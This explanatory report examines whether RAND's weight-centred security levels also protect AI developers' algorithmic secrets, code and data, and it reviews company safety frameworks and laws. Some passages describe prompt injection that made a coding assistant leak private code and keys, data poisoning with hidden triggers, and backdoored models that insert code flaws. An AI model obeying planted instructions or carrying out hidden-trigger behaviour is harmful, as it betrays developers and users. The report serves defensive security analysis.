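# Do Security Levels Built Around Model Weights Protect Algorithmic Secrets and Other AI Assets?

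## What AI developers hold and how weight security levels work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier AI models, which are at least as capable as the best models of their time. Training takes computing power, data and algorithms, and costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. It produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so developers grade their security mostly by how hard the file is to steal.

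The best-known scheme for securing model weights comes from RAND, a US nonprofit research organization. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes five security levels, each meant to stop one class.

AI developers hold more than model weights. Their researchers know unpublished techniques, and their servers store source code, training data and copies of unreleased models. Some of this could help a rival build its own frontier model. A developer can guard its weights very well and still lose these other assets when an employee talks to an outsider, changes jobs or publishes a paper.

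### What a thief could take

A neural network's weights are the billions of numbers that software adjusts during training until the network predicts well. RAND cites estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $78 million to train and that its weights file is terabytes in size. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

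Customers normally use such a model through an application programming interface (API), sending requests over the internet and getting answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for abuse and block an account. A thief who runs the stolen file on other machines avoids both controls, and can also train away the model's refusals to help with, say, a weapon. The 2023 leak of Meta's original Llama model was an early example. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, played down the leak as a security event because Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone who asked and meant to publish it anyway. Nevo said the lesson from the leak was that guardrails do not hold when they come only from fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model.

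Developers save copies of the weights as training goes on, and each copy is a checkpoint. Some checkpoints become products and many never leave the company. Take a copy saved after the main training run but before the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests: it has most of the finished model's knowledge and none of its guardrails. A thief could run it as it stands or carry on the training from there. OpenAI, in a statement of October 2023 that VentureBeat quoted, named "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as something its safeguards were there to protect. A checkpoint is a weight file, so a scheme for guarding weights ought to cover it, and RAND did count the training run and the research environment among the five settings in which a model needs protection. (The other three are the developer's internal use, the public API, and machines that a customer runs independently.)

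Unlike model weights, an algorithmic insight need not be a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defined the term as new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially better. Some insights concern the training itself, including the model's architecture, which is the structure engineers give it before training begins. One example is the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models now use. Other insights apply after the main training run. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Still others make a trained model cheaper to run or better at a task.

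An insight is an algorithmic secret until it is published, as the transformer and RLHF have been. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) said such a secret can be as small as a couple of lines of code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of a stolen algorithmic secret by imagining a thief who obtained RLHF before its inventors described it in public. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. They would still have needed chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who had them.

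A training recipe is the full combination of techniques, settings and data choices behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose recipe needs far less computing power than its competitors' to reach a given level of capability. Such a recipe exists in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. In the worst version of this scenario, an employee pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of colleagues can read. A thief with a data center could use it to train comparable models at much lower cost.

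Many of these ideas are written into source code, which includes the programs that clean the data, spread training across thousands of chips and serve the finished model to customers. A single training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. The hacker group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, and RAND lists Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. A thief who stole an AI developer's code could skip much of the engineering needed to make an idea work at scale, and could learn unpublished techniques from it. Thiergart adds that leaked secrets also leave a company open to better-informed sabotage.

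Training data is the text, images and other material used in the training run. GPT-4's was rumored to exceed ten terabytes. Much of this material comes from the public web, but how a developer processes it matters a good deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite C4, a public collection of cleaned web text, as an example of how filtering choices can materially change a model's performance. They class a raw dataset as data, but the method for building a good one as an algorithmic insight. A thief who took a finished dataset would save the cost of collecting and cleaning it. Small datasets can also be worth stealing, since fine-tuning on a well-chosen one can make a model much more reliable in one field.

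Stealing one asset can reveal part of another. A thief who has the weights can work out some of the algorithmic choices used to produce them, while one who has only the training recipe must still pay for a training run to get weights.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it would probably stop, and gives the level and the class the same number. It calls these classes operational capacities (OCs) and defines them by the people, time, money, tools and initial access available for a single operation. RAND first called the levels SL1 to SL5. The 2026 study renamed them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from the separate levels it proposes for insights.

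The table gives the attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint unchanged, together with one typical measure from each level.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | WSL1 | Staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password |
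| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | WSL2 | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | WSL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | WSL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
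| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | WSL5 | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, and tenfold at the other two steps. An OC1 attacker also starts with no tools or access, whereas attackers in the two highest classes can rely on a state for legal cover and intercepted communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a few priorities.

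OC3 is unusual because it groups criminal syndicates with the company's own staff. A disgruntled employee may have little money or hacking skill but still be a senior member of the research team. RAND grouped the two because a robust defense against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND notes that a company at WSL2 has therefore not yet dealt with insiders, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

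Each level includes everything below it. At WSL1 a company does little more than use modern commercial platforms properly. At WSL2 it applies industry best practice everywhere and gathers the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. At WSL3 employees can still query or fine-tune the model, but through an interface that does not let them simply copy the file. From WSL4 on, the company builds the most critical safeguards, including the limit on output speed, into hardware instead of trusting software. If that limit were one megabyte per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out. At WSL5 the rules on data transfer are so strict that even people with approved access could not carry large amounts of data out of the room. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at WSL3 to four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5, so that the weights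 stay safe when one layer fails.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND first assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters, then adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation. Eight methods were rated realistic only for OC4 and OC5 attackers, so some measures appear only in the top levels.

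For these scores, an attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, even as one step in a longer chain. Control over a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. That exclusion is sensible for weights, since such a device brings the attacker no closer to the file, but it matters for other assets because the same device might well hold a researcher's notes.

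The experts largely agreed on WSL1 and WSL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the WSL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about limits on output speed, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach WSL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

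Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give US labs the option of WSL5 within three years. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier labs were finishing WSL2 and moving into WSL3, that a few might have started on WSL4, and that some were much further behind. Her estimate is now old, and she noted that nobody states labs' levels publicly.

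### Why RAND chose weights

RAND gave two reasons for building its security levels around weights. One is that a thief skips the work and expense of producing them. To produce weights like those of GPT-4, a developer needs thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year), an enormous body of data and all the algorithmic improvements that go into the training. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. The thief pays only for inference (running the trained model), which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also has to know the architecture, but might infer it from the structure of the file. Nevo conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that this does not always work completely and that the thief needs some skill in machine learning, but he thought both obstacles minor compared with producing the weights.

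Rodriguez raised the objection that a stolen model soon becomes obsolete, and Nevo replied that how much this matters depends on the danger one has in mind. It matters somewhat in economic competition between countries, although a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise be. It matters very little for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better model comes out. His answer also indicates that security levels built around weights are best suited to keeping one dangerous model out of the wrong hands. They are less suited to stopping a rival that wants to build frontier models year after year, because a stolen model becomes outdated while know-how carries over to the next one.

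The other reason is that RAND found weights easier to secure than the alternatives, though still hard. A file of several terabytes is slow to copy, and defenders can watch for it. Few people need to read the whole file, because most work with a model can be done through an interface. Nevo used an example to show why the number of readers matters. If 50 employees can read the weights, the chief executive is 98% sure that each of them won't leak the file, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third. Some of RAND's experts therefore wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, though others thought this neither necessary nor feasible.

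A developer can hardly limit who knows a model's architecture, because the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it faster need to know its design. The design is also small enough to send over a network or for an engineer to memorize. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. That argument is weaker for data that a developer creates or curates in-house.

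RAND set architecture aside partly because it is hard to protect, which usually also makes an asset easier to steal. This practical reason is not evidence that the other assets matter less than weights, so the security levels should not be read as a ranking of which assets are worth protecting.

RAND wrote that keeping the architecture, training data and source code confidential "plays a crucial role in an AI system's overall security posture", but it left all three out of scope, along with tampering and the abuse of public APIs. It included the research environment, but by that it meant mainly work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and it excluded research on smaller models. Researchers often try new techniques on small models first because the runs are cheap, so the security levels don't cover some of the places where insights originate. When Rodriguez asked why the team had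 not chosen the code base or powerful algorithms instead, Nevo said that these also needed securing and that his team had decided to "at least start there", with the weights.

RAND thinks that meeting WSL4 would probably protect a company's weights from most operations by a capable state. RAND never claimed that it would also protect the company's training recipe from those operations. It is an open question whether companies writing safety policies, or legislators writing statutes, treat a weight security level as a measure of AI security in general.

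## Which weight controls also protect knowledge, code and data

Some of the controls a company adopts to secure its weights to WSL3 or WSL4 also protect its other assets. Updated laptops and strong logins protect everything an employee can open, but a limit on how fast data can leave a server protects only large assets. Whether a control also protects a piece of know-how depends on how that know-how differs from a weight file.

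### Why one recipe sits in several places

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to secure: complexity and size, access, medium and location, and observability.

Complexity and size matter because one person can memorize a new prompt format or tuning trick that takes only a few sentences to explain, but nobody can memorize the code of a whole training pipeline. Access means the number of people who need the insight for their jobs. A small research team can sometimes keep a technique to itself, but many techniques become useful only when engineers and IT staff apply them, and each extra person gives an attacker another target.

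Medium and location describe where the insight is, such as in a design document, source code, the weights themselves, a slide for executives or somebody's head. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product. For example, they can easily notice and copy the general idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

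A weight file is fairly easy to guard because it is enormous and sits in known places. A training recipe is much harder to guard because it exists in code, in documents and in developers' memories. A thief can copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to talk, so a company has to block all three routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore did not try to match individual controls to types of insight.

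They also found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Five weight controls and what else they cover

Centralizing weights on monitored servers starts at WSL2, and RAND calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it also rules out whole categories of attack on laptops and other devices. An unreleased checkpoint gets the same benefit if the company tracks it as carefully as a released model.

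Weight controls only partly protect a code repository, the shared store where programmers keep their work. The main copy can stay on a server, but programmers often work on local copies. Insights also collect in abandoned repositories, email attachments and drafts of papers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that isolating this information completely may not be feasible.

Central storage does little to protect messages in an internal discussion channel. They are already on a server, often an outside vendor's, and every member can read them from a laptop. In the hypothetical case of the employee who pastes a training recipe into a chat channel, a colleague then downloads the document to her own machine. An attacker needs access only to that machine or to the account of any one person in the channel. The company in this scenario keeps no access log, so it cannot find out how many copies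 exist.

The protection offered by limits on outgoing data, which RAND introduces at WSL4, depends entirely on file size. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte weight file takes about 11.6 days to send, while a 20-kilobyte written recipe (a little over 3,000 words of plain text) takes 0.02 seconds. A security team has a fair chance of spotting and stopping an unusual transfer that lasts 11 days, but the recipe's transfer is too short to be spotted from its duration. Making the recipe take 11.6 days as well would mean capping output at one character every 50 seconds, which would make the system unusable.

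Code is nearly as exposed as the recipe. A pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is two megabytes and could be copied out in two seconds. A ten-terabyte dataset would take almost four months, so a rate limit could protect large datasets very well. But the limit in RAND's levels applies only where the weights are stored, so it doesn't protect a dataset on another server. RAND also expects frontier models to keep growing, which would make bulk theft of weights even slower, but there is no reason to expect descriptions of training techniques to get longer.

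The WSL3 interface that keeps staff from copying the weights works because people can get answers from a model without seeing its weights. Knowledge can't be separated from its use in this way, because an engineer who applies a training technique usually has to understand it and will still understand it afterwards. The approach works partly for code and data. A company could let most researchers launch training runs without opening the underlying programs, or train on a dataset without downloading it, but whoever improves the code still has to read it. The approach doesn't work for a discussion channel, because people join it to read the messages.

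The interface does protect architectural choices that a thief could infer from a stolen weight file. RAND also proposes measures against attackers who study a model's answers. At WSL3 the company limits the number of requests from one login, and at WSL5 the model takes the same time to answer every request. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that outsiders might partly infer an architecture from clues such as response time. Constant timing should therefore hide that clue too, although RAND proposed it to protect the weights.

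Yet a company can secure the interface to a model's weights and still leak insights through the model's answers. Internal AI assistants often have permission to search far more of the company's code than any single employee does, so an assistant may suggest lines from a repository that the person asking has no right to open. Controls on copying weights don't prevent this kind of leak, because the weights are never copied.

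Such a leak can be accidental, or an attacker can cause it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2025 that planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, reveal source code and secret keys from private repositories.

Reducing the number of people with access helps protect any secret, but a company has to do it separately for each one. Suppose it cuts access to the weights to 20 people while 200 know its main training techniques. With the 98% figure that Nevo used, and again assuming that people act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is about 67% for the weights and under 2% for the techniques. The second figure is probably too low, since few of the 200 would know the whole recipe, but a short access list for the weights still does little to protect everything else.

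RAND recommends giving staff only the permissions their work requires, starting at WSL1. Applying that rule strictly also limits how many people can read repositories and chat channels. But many people need the knowledge for their work, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization, which divides up the knowledge itself. They call it the biggest departure from weight security.

Of the controls designed for weights, network and device hardening carries over best to knowledge, code and data. RAND puts these measures in a category for the network and "other (nonweight) sensitive assets". They include frequent software updates, encrypted disks, email security, office security and careful disposal of printed pages. All of them help protect a recipe or a repository, and secure logins help keep outsiders out of a chat channel. These measures matter a great deal because the experts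 whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed passwords and misconfigured systems as feasible routes to insights even for OC1 amateurs.

These general measures make up a smaller share of the measures added at higher levels. The table counts the new measures in RAND's overview of each level, using RAND's two categories.

| Level | New measures for the weights | New measures for the network and other sensitive assets |
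|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | 5 | 17 |
| WSL2 | 8 | 17 |
| WSL3 | 17 | 8 |
| WSL4 | 12 | 10 |
| WSL5 | 10 | 2 |

The count is crude because some measures are far bigger than others, and the table leaves out staff training, insider-threat programs and security testing, which protect several assets at once. A company also keeps the measures from the lower levels as it moves up. Even so, up to WSL2 most of the effort goes into general security, and from WSL3 on the weights get the larger share. The two additions for other assets at WSL5 are strict limits on who may supply software and hardware. A company that moves from WSL4 to WSL5 puts its stored weights on an isolated network, but RAND does not ask it to isolate its researchers' laptops or chat system.

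### The attacks on weights and insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also measured the overlap in attack methods. They list 44 methods of attack on insights, 38 taken from the 2024 weight study and six they added. When the two lists are compared, only about 30 of the 38 have the same or nearly the same name in both. The other eight, which include seduction, the removal of devices and leakage through coding assistants, have no entry of their own in the 2024 list. Some may be forms of broader entries there, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they modified several methods substantially.

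A defense that is enough to protect weights may not be enough to protect insights or code, even against the same method of attack. Someone who eavesdrops on a researcher might pick up a password, which is only one of many steps towards stealing the weights. If the researcher is explaining a new technique, the eavesdropper learns it directly. Equipment that picks up a computer's stray radio signals is far too slow to collect a weight file, but it could capture a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give surveillance a much higher priority for insights than it had for weights.

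Three of the six new methods involve watching or listening. External surveillance works from outside the building, for example with a camera pointed at a window. Internal surveillance relies on a device hidden inside, such as the bug in a carved seal that the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. The bug was not found until 1952. Shoulder surfing means looking at somebody's screen in an open office, on a train or at a conference.

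Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite trials from 2016 in which friendly hackers tried to see sensitive information at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The trials covered sensitive information of any kind, so they do not show how often a glance would yield a usable AI technique. But techniques are more exposed to this than model weights are, because a photograph of a whiteboard can capture a whole method, while a terabyte of weights is too much to convey through a screen or conversation.

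Elicitation is a fourth addition. An adversary steers an apparently ordinary conversation towards secrets without the other person realizing that it is an intelligence operation. AI researchers discuss their work with outsiders at conferences and dinners, and they may not know which details their employer wants to keep private. The fifth is the risk from former employees. A good researcher can explain from memory why a training run worked, even though nobody can memorize a model's billions of weights.

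The sixth method, staged data poisoning, is more speculative. An attacker slips material into the training data so that a particular cue makes the finished model copy sensitive information to a less secure place or hide it in its answers. RAND left data poisoning out of its 2024 list because it was less likely to contribute to weight theft. A model's answers carry very little data compared with a terabyte-scale weight file, but they can fit a paragraph describing a training method.

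Security staff at frontier companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that this worried them. The evidence cited is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models a hidden trigger. The models inserted security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behavior. This result makes a lasting trigger plausible, but the experiment did not involve a model smuggling out company secrets.

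### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, and the intrusion did not expose the code behind them, so the weights apparently did not leak. The fullest account is *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star.

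The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) repeats the Times's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation. In the comments The Star printed, an OpenAI spokesperson did not deny the intrusion, but she said the company disagreed with many of former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims about its work. Aschenbrenner had written to the board after the breach and had argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

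For weight security, this looks like a success, since the barrier between the messaging system and the model systems held. Under RAND's 2024 scoring, the theft of the design details would not have counted as a successful attack unless the forum held something that helped the hacker get closer to the weights. Limiting output from the weight store or using an interface that prevents copying of the weights would have made no difference. Stronger logins or a smaller forum might have helped, but the published account does not explain how the hacker got in.

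OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign state and saw no threat to national security, and the company did not inform the FBI. If they were right, this was probably not the kind of state operation that WSL4 and WSL5 are meant to stop, but the hacker still obtained design details of OpenAI's technology.

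The press accounts do not identify the technologies involved, so outsiders cannot judge how much the details were worth. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society if someone stole its designs. She was referring to that year's models, and she acknowledged that such a theft might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road".

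## What company frameworks and laws require developers to protect

Most frontier AI developers publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they plan to have in place by the time a model has them. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. Almost all of these frameworks and laws name model weights as the asset to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI also named training techniques or algorithmic secrets in their first frameworks in 2023, but both later replaced those passages with more general wording.

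### Anthropic's early duty to protect training techniques

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-3 applied to models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

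For ASL-3 models, Anthropic (2023) promised security strong enough that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal the weights and states would need to spend heavily to succeed. It also promised to restrict "training techniques and model hyperparameters" to people who needed to know them. (Hyperparameters are settings engineers choose for a training run, such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights.) Anthropic said it wanted to avoid the spread of dangerous models, so it presented secrecy about training as a safety measure as well as a way to protect its business.

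The same commitments covered more than weights in two other ways. Anthropic put "model weight and code security" under one heading and made full compartmentalization of code access a goal to reach before ASL-3. It also applied the ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training, including between the main training run and RLHF, so the standard covered unreleased checkpoints. The main commitments did not name training data.

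Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, replacing detailed lists of safeguards with broader descriptions of the security it wanted to achieve. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes the ASL-3 security plan that accompanied the rewrite. The plan uses several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role to control access to sensitive assets "including training techniques and hyperparameters". It also includes monitoring of access to weights and "high value IP". But Anthropic labeled the plan non-binding, so what had been a duty in 2023 became a description of what the company expected to do.

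By May 2025 the binding standard no longer named training techniques. It required Anthropic to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic still promised access controls around "sensitive assets", a phrase that could include a training recipe. For the two 2025 revisions, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists only changes to capability thresholds and insider threats. The requirement to protect training techniques therefore very probably disappeared in the October 2024 rewrite, although the changelog does not record or explain its removal.

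The May 2025 version also shows how a focus on weights affects the treatment of employees. Anthropic defined a basic insider risk as someone without access to the systems that process weights, and a sophisticated one as someone who has such access or can request it. It promised to guard against basic insiders but placed sophisticated ones outside the ASL-3 standard, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that those few did not change the overall risk much. By this definition, a senior researcher who knows the whole training recipe but can't reach the weights is only a basic risk. Classifying insiders by their access makes sense for weight theft, but for algorithmic secrets it would be better to classify them by what they know.

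Anthropic activated ASL-3 that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security half of the standard as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained".

### Anthropic's current policy and roadmap

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

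Anthropic's security recommendations all concern weights. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of weights. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 (WSL4). In both cases, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

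Anthropic also recommends roughly WSL4 for models that could automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency together produce a ninefold increase, and doubling the pace would make that 81-fold over the same period.

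In this illustration, better algorithms contribute as much as more computing power. A model that does AI research would also produce new algorithmic insights, which a thief could take without taking the model. Yet Anthropic's recommendation for defending against outside attackers at this threshold refers to "theft of model weights".

Compartmentalization remains in the 2026 policy, but its purpose has changed. In 2023, Anthropic wanted it to keep training techniques from spreading. Now the company recommends it to give AI models fewer opportunities for sabotage and to stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on using models internally. Some of the same barriers might also protect algorithmic secrets, but a company could prevent an employee from secretly modifying a model while still letting hundreds of people read how it was trained.

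The current policy lets Anthropic redact training methods from its Risk Reports, the regular public assessments of its models' dangers. Until July 2026, the company promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization". So Anthropic restricts sensitive information inside the company, but the policy treats this as an exception to transparency and sets no standard for how well the company must protect its training methods from theft.

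The policy can also require Anthropic to share secrets more widely. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see each section with almost nothing removed. Anthropic says it would not withhold material from these reviewers merely to reduce the risk of a leak. The reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. Each reviewer is another person a spy could target, though independent scrutiny seems worth that risk.

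Anthropic sets out its concrete goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." An attacker could compromise training by tampering with it or by stealing the method, and the public wording does not make clear which Anthropic means. The company redacts parts of the roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, so it may protect more than it discloses.

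Anthropic also aims, by January 2027, to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. This could help catch an employee who downloads an unusual number of research documents, but not one who explains a technique in a private conversation. The records might also reveal a great deal about how Anthropic develops its models, so the company would need to guard them closely.

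Anthropic came closest to a separate program for algorithmic secrets in February 2026, when it listed seven candidate security projects. One of them, according to *Previous goals* (2026), was an attempt "to identify our most valuable algorithmic IP" and find a way to give it additional protection. The wording suggests the company had not yet finished working out which secrets mattered most. Anthropic had promised to begin one to three of the projects by April, and it chose two others instead.

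One was a small mock-up of its research and other key work under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other was a method for proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had altered the model. The mock-up could eventually help protect algorithmic secrets because it covers the systems researchers use. But in May 2026, Anthropic reported that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such security would reduce productivity. It also planned to move inference systems into isolated environments soon, a first step that would mainly protect weights.

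In *Frontier Model Security*, a set of recommendations for governments and AI companies, Anthropic called for broader protection that covers advanced models, their weights "and the research that feeds into them".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The company said it would harden security against theft if a model reached "high" risk in any of the categories it tracked. This might require restricting access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights" to a limited list of people. OpenAI mentioned both assets, but it gave restricted access as an example of what it might do, not as a firm duty.

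In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI instead listed its security measures by type, such as layered defenses, access management and supply-chain security. These measures can protect know-how as well as weights, but listing them by type does not commit OpenAI to any particular level of protection for algorithmic secrets.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends a level for each dangerous capability, from level 2 for help with biological weapons to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. It adopts RAND's general principles but not the specific measures RAND listed for each level. Its security recommendations cover exfiltration, which means removing the model's weights from the company without permission.

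Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers should in principle protect every stage of development, from data to post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a product). But it identifies the post-trained weights as probably the most immediate target. This priority makes sense if the main worry is misuse, but it makes less sense if the thief is a rival that wants to train its own models.

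All three companies also tie their security to the capabilities of a particular model, strengthening their defenses when it becomes good enough at, for example, helping with biological weapons. This system does not suit algorithmic insights well, because researchers often test ideas on small models that fall far below any threshold. A company could find a technique that makes its next frontier model much cheaper to train without triggering any new security requirement.

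### What the laws cover

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Like the frameworks, the laws focus on weights.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

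The duty therefore covers only unreleased weights, but the law does not define "unreleased". The most natural reading excludes weights that the developer has made available for download. A model that customers can use only through an API would still be covered, because its weights have never left the company's control. Unreleased checkpoints would also be covered, but training recipes, source code and datasets are not.

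SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security for the weights either. It requires developers to describe their practices and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could therefore bind itself to protect algorithmic secrets by adding them to its framework, but it has little legal reason to do so, since it could be penalized for breaking any promise it adds. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so wording in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become a legal duty.

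The law mentions trade secrets only to let developers redact them from the documents they publish. Trade-secret law lets a company sue someone who steals its confidential information. Neither the redaction provision nor trade-secret law requires an AI developer to protect its training recipe from a foreign intelligence agency.

California's rules on reporting incidents are narrower still. They cover unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, only when this causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter law in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026. The proposal drops that condition and would count any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Stealing a training recipe would not by itself meet that definition.

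New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorized access to their frontier models and to report incidents including the theft of model weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act is unlikely to create a separate duty to protect algorithmic insights, since both the original bill and California's law focus on models and their weights.

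The EU's AI Act goes further, although only in its explanatory text. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 suggests that companies could meet this duty by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty. Still, Recital 115 contains the clearest mention of algorithms in any of the AI laws discussed here.

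Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. The code's security chapter is more specific about weights than about algorithms. Companies that sign must protect "unreleased model parameters", another name for weights, and harden the interfaces through which people reach them. They must also defend against insider threats and maintain general network security, which would incidentally protect some know-how. A model is exempt from these commitments if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. That makes sense for weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but the company's unpublished techniques might still be valuable.

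### Critical technical artifacts

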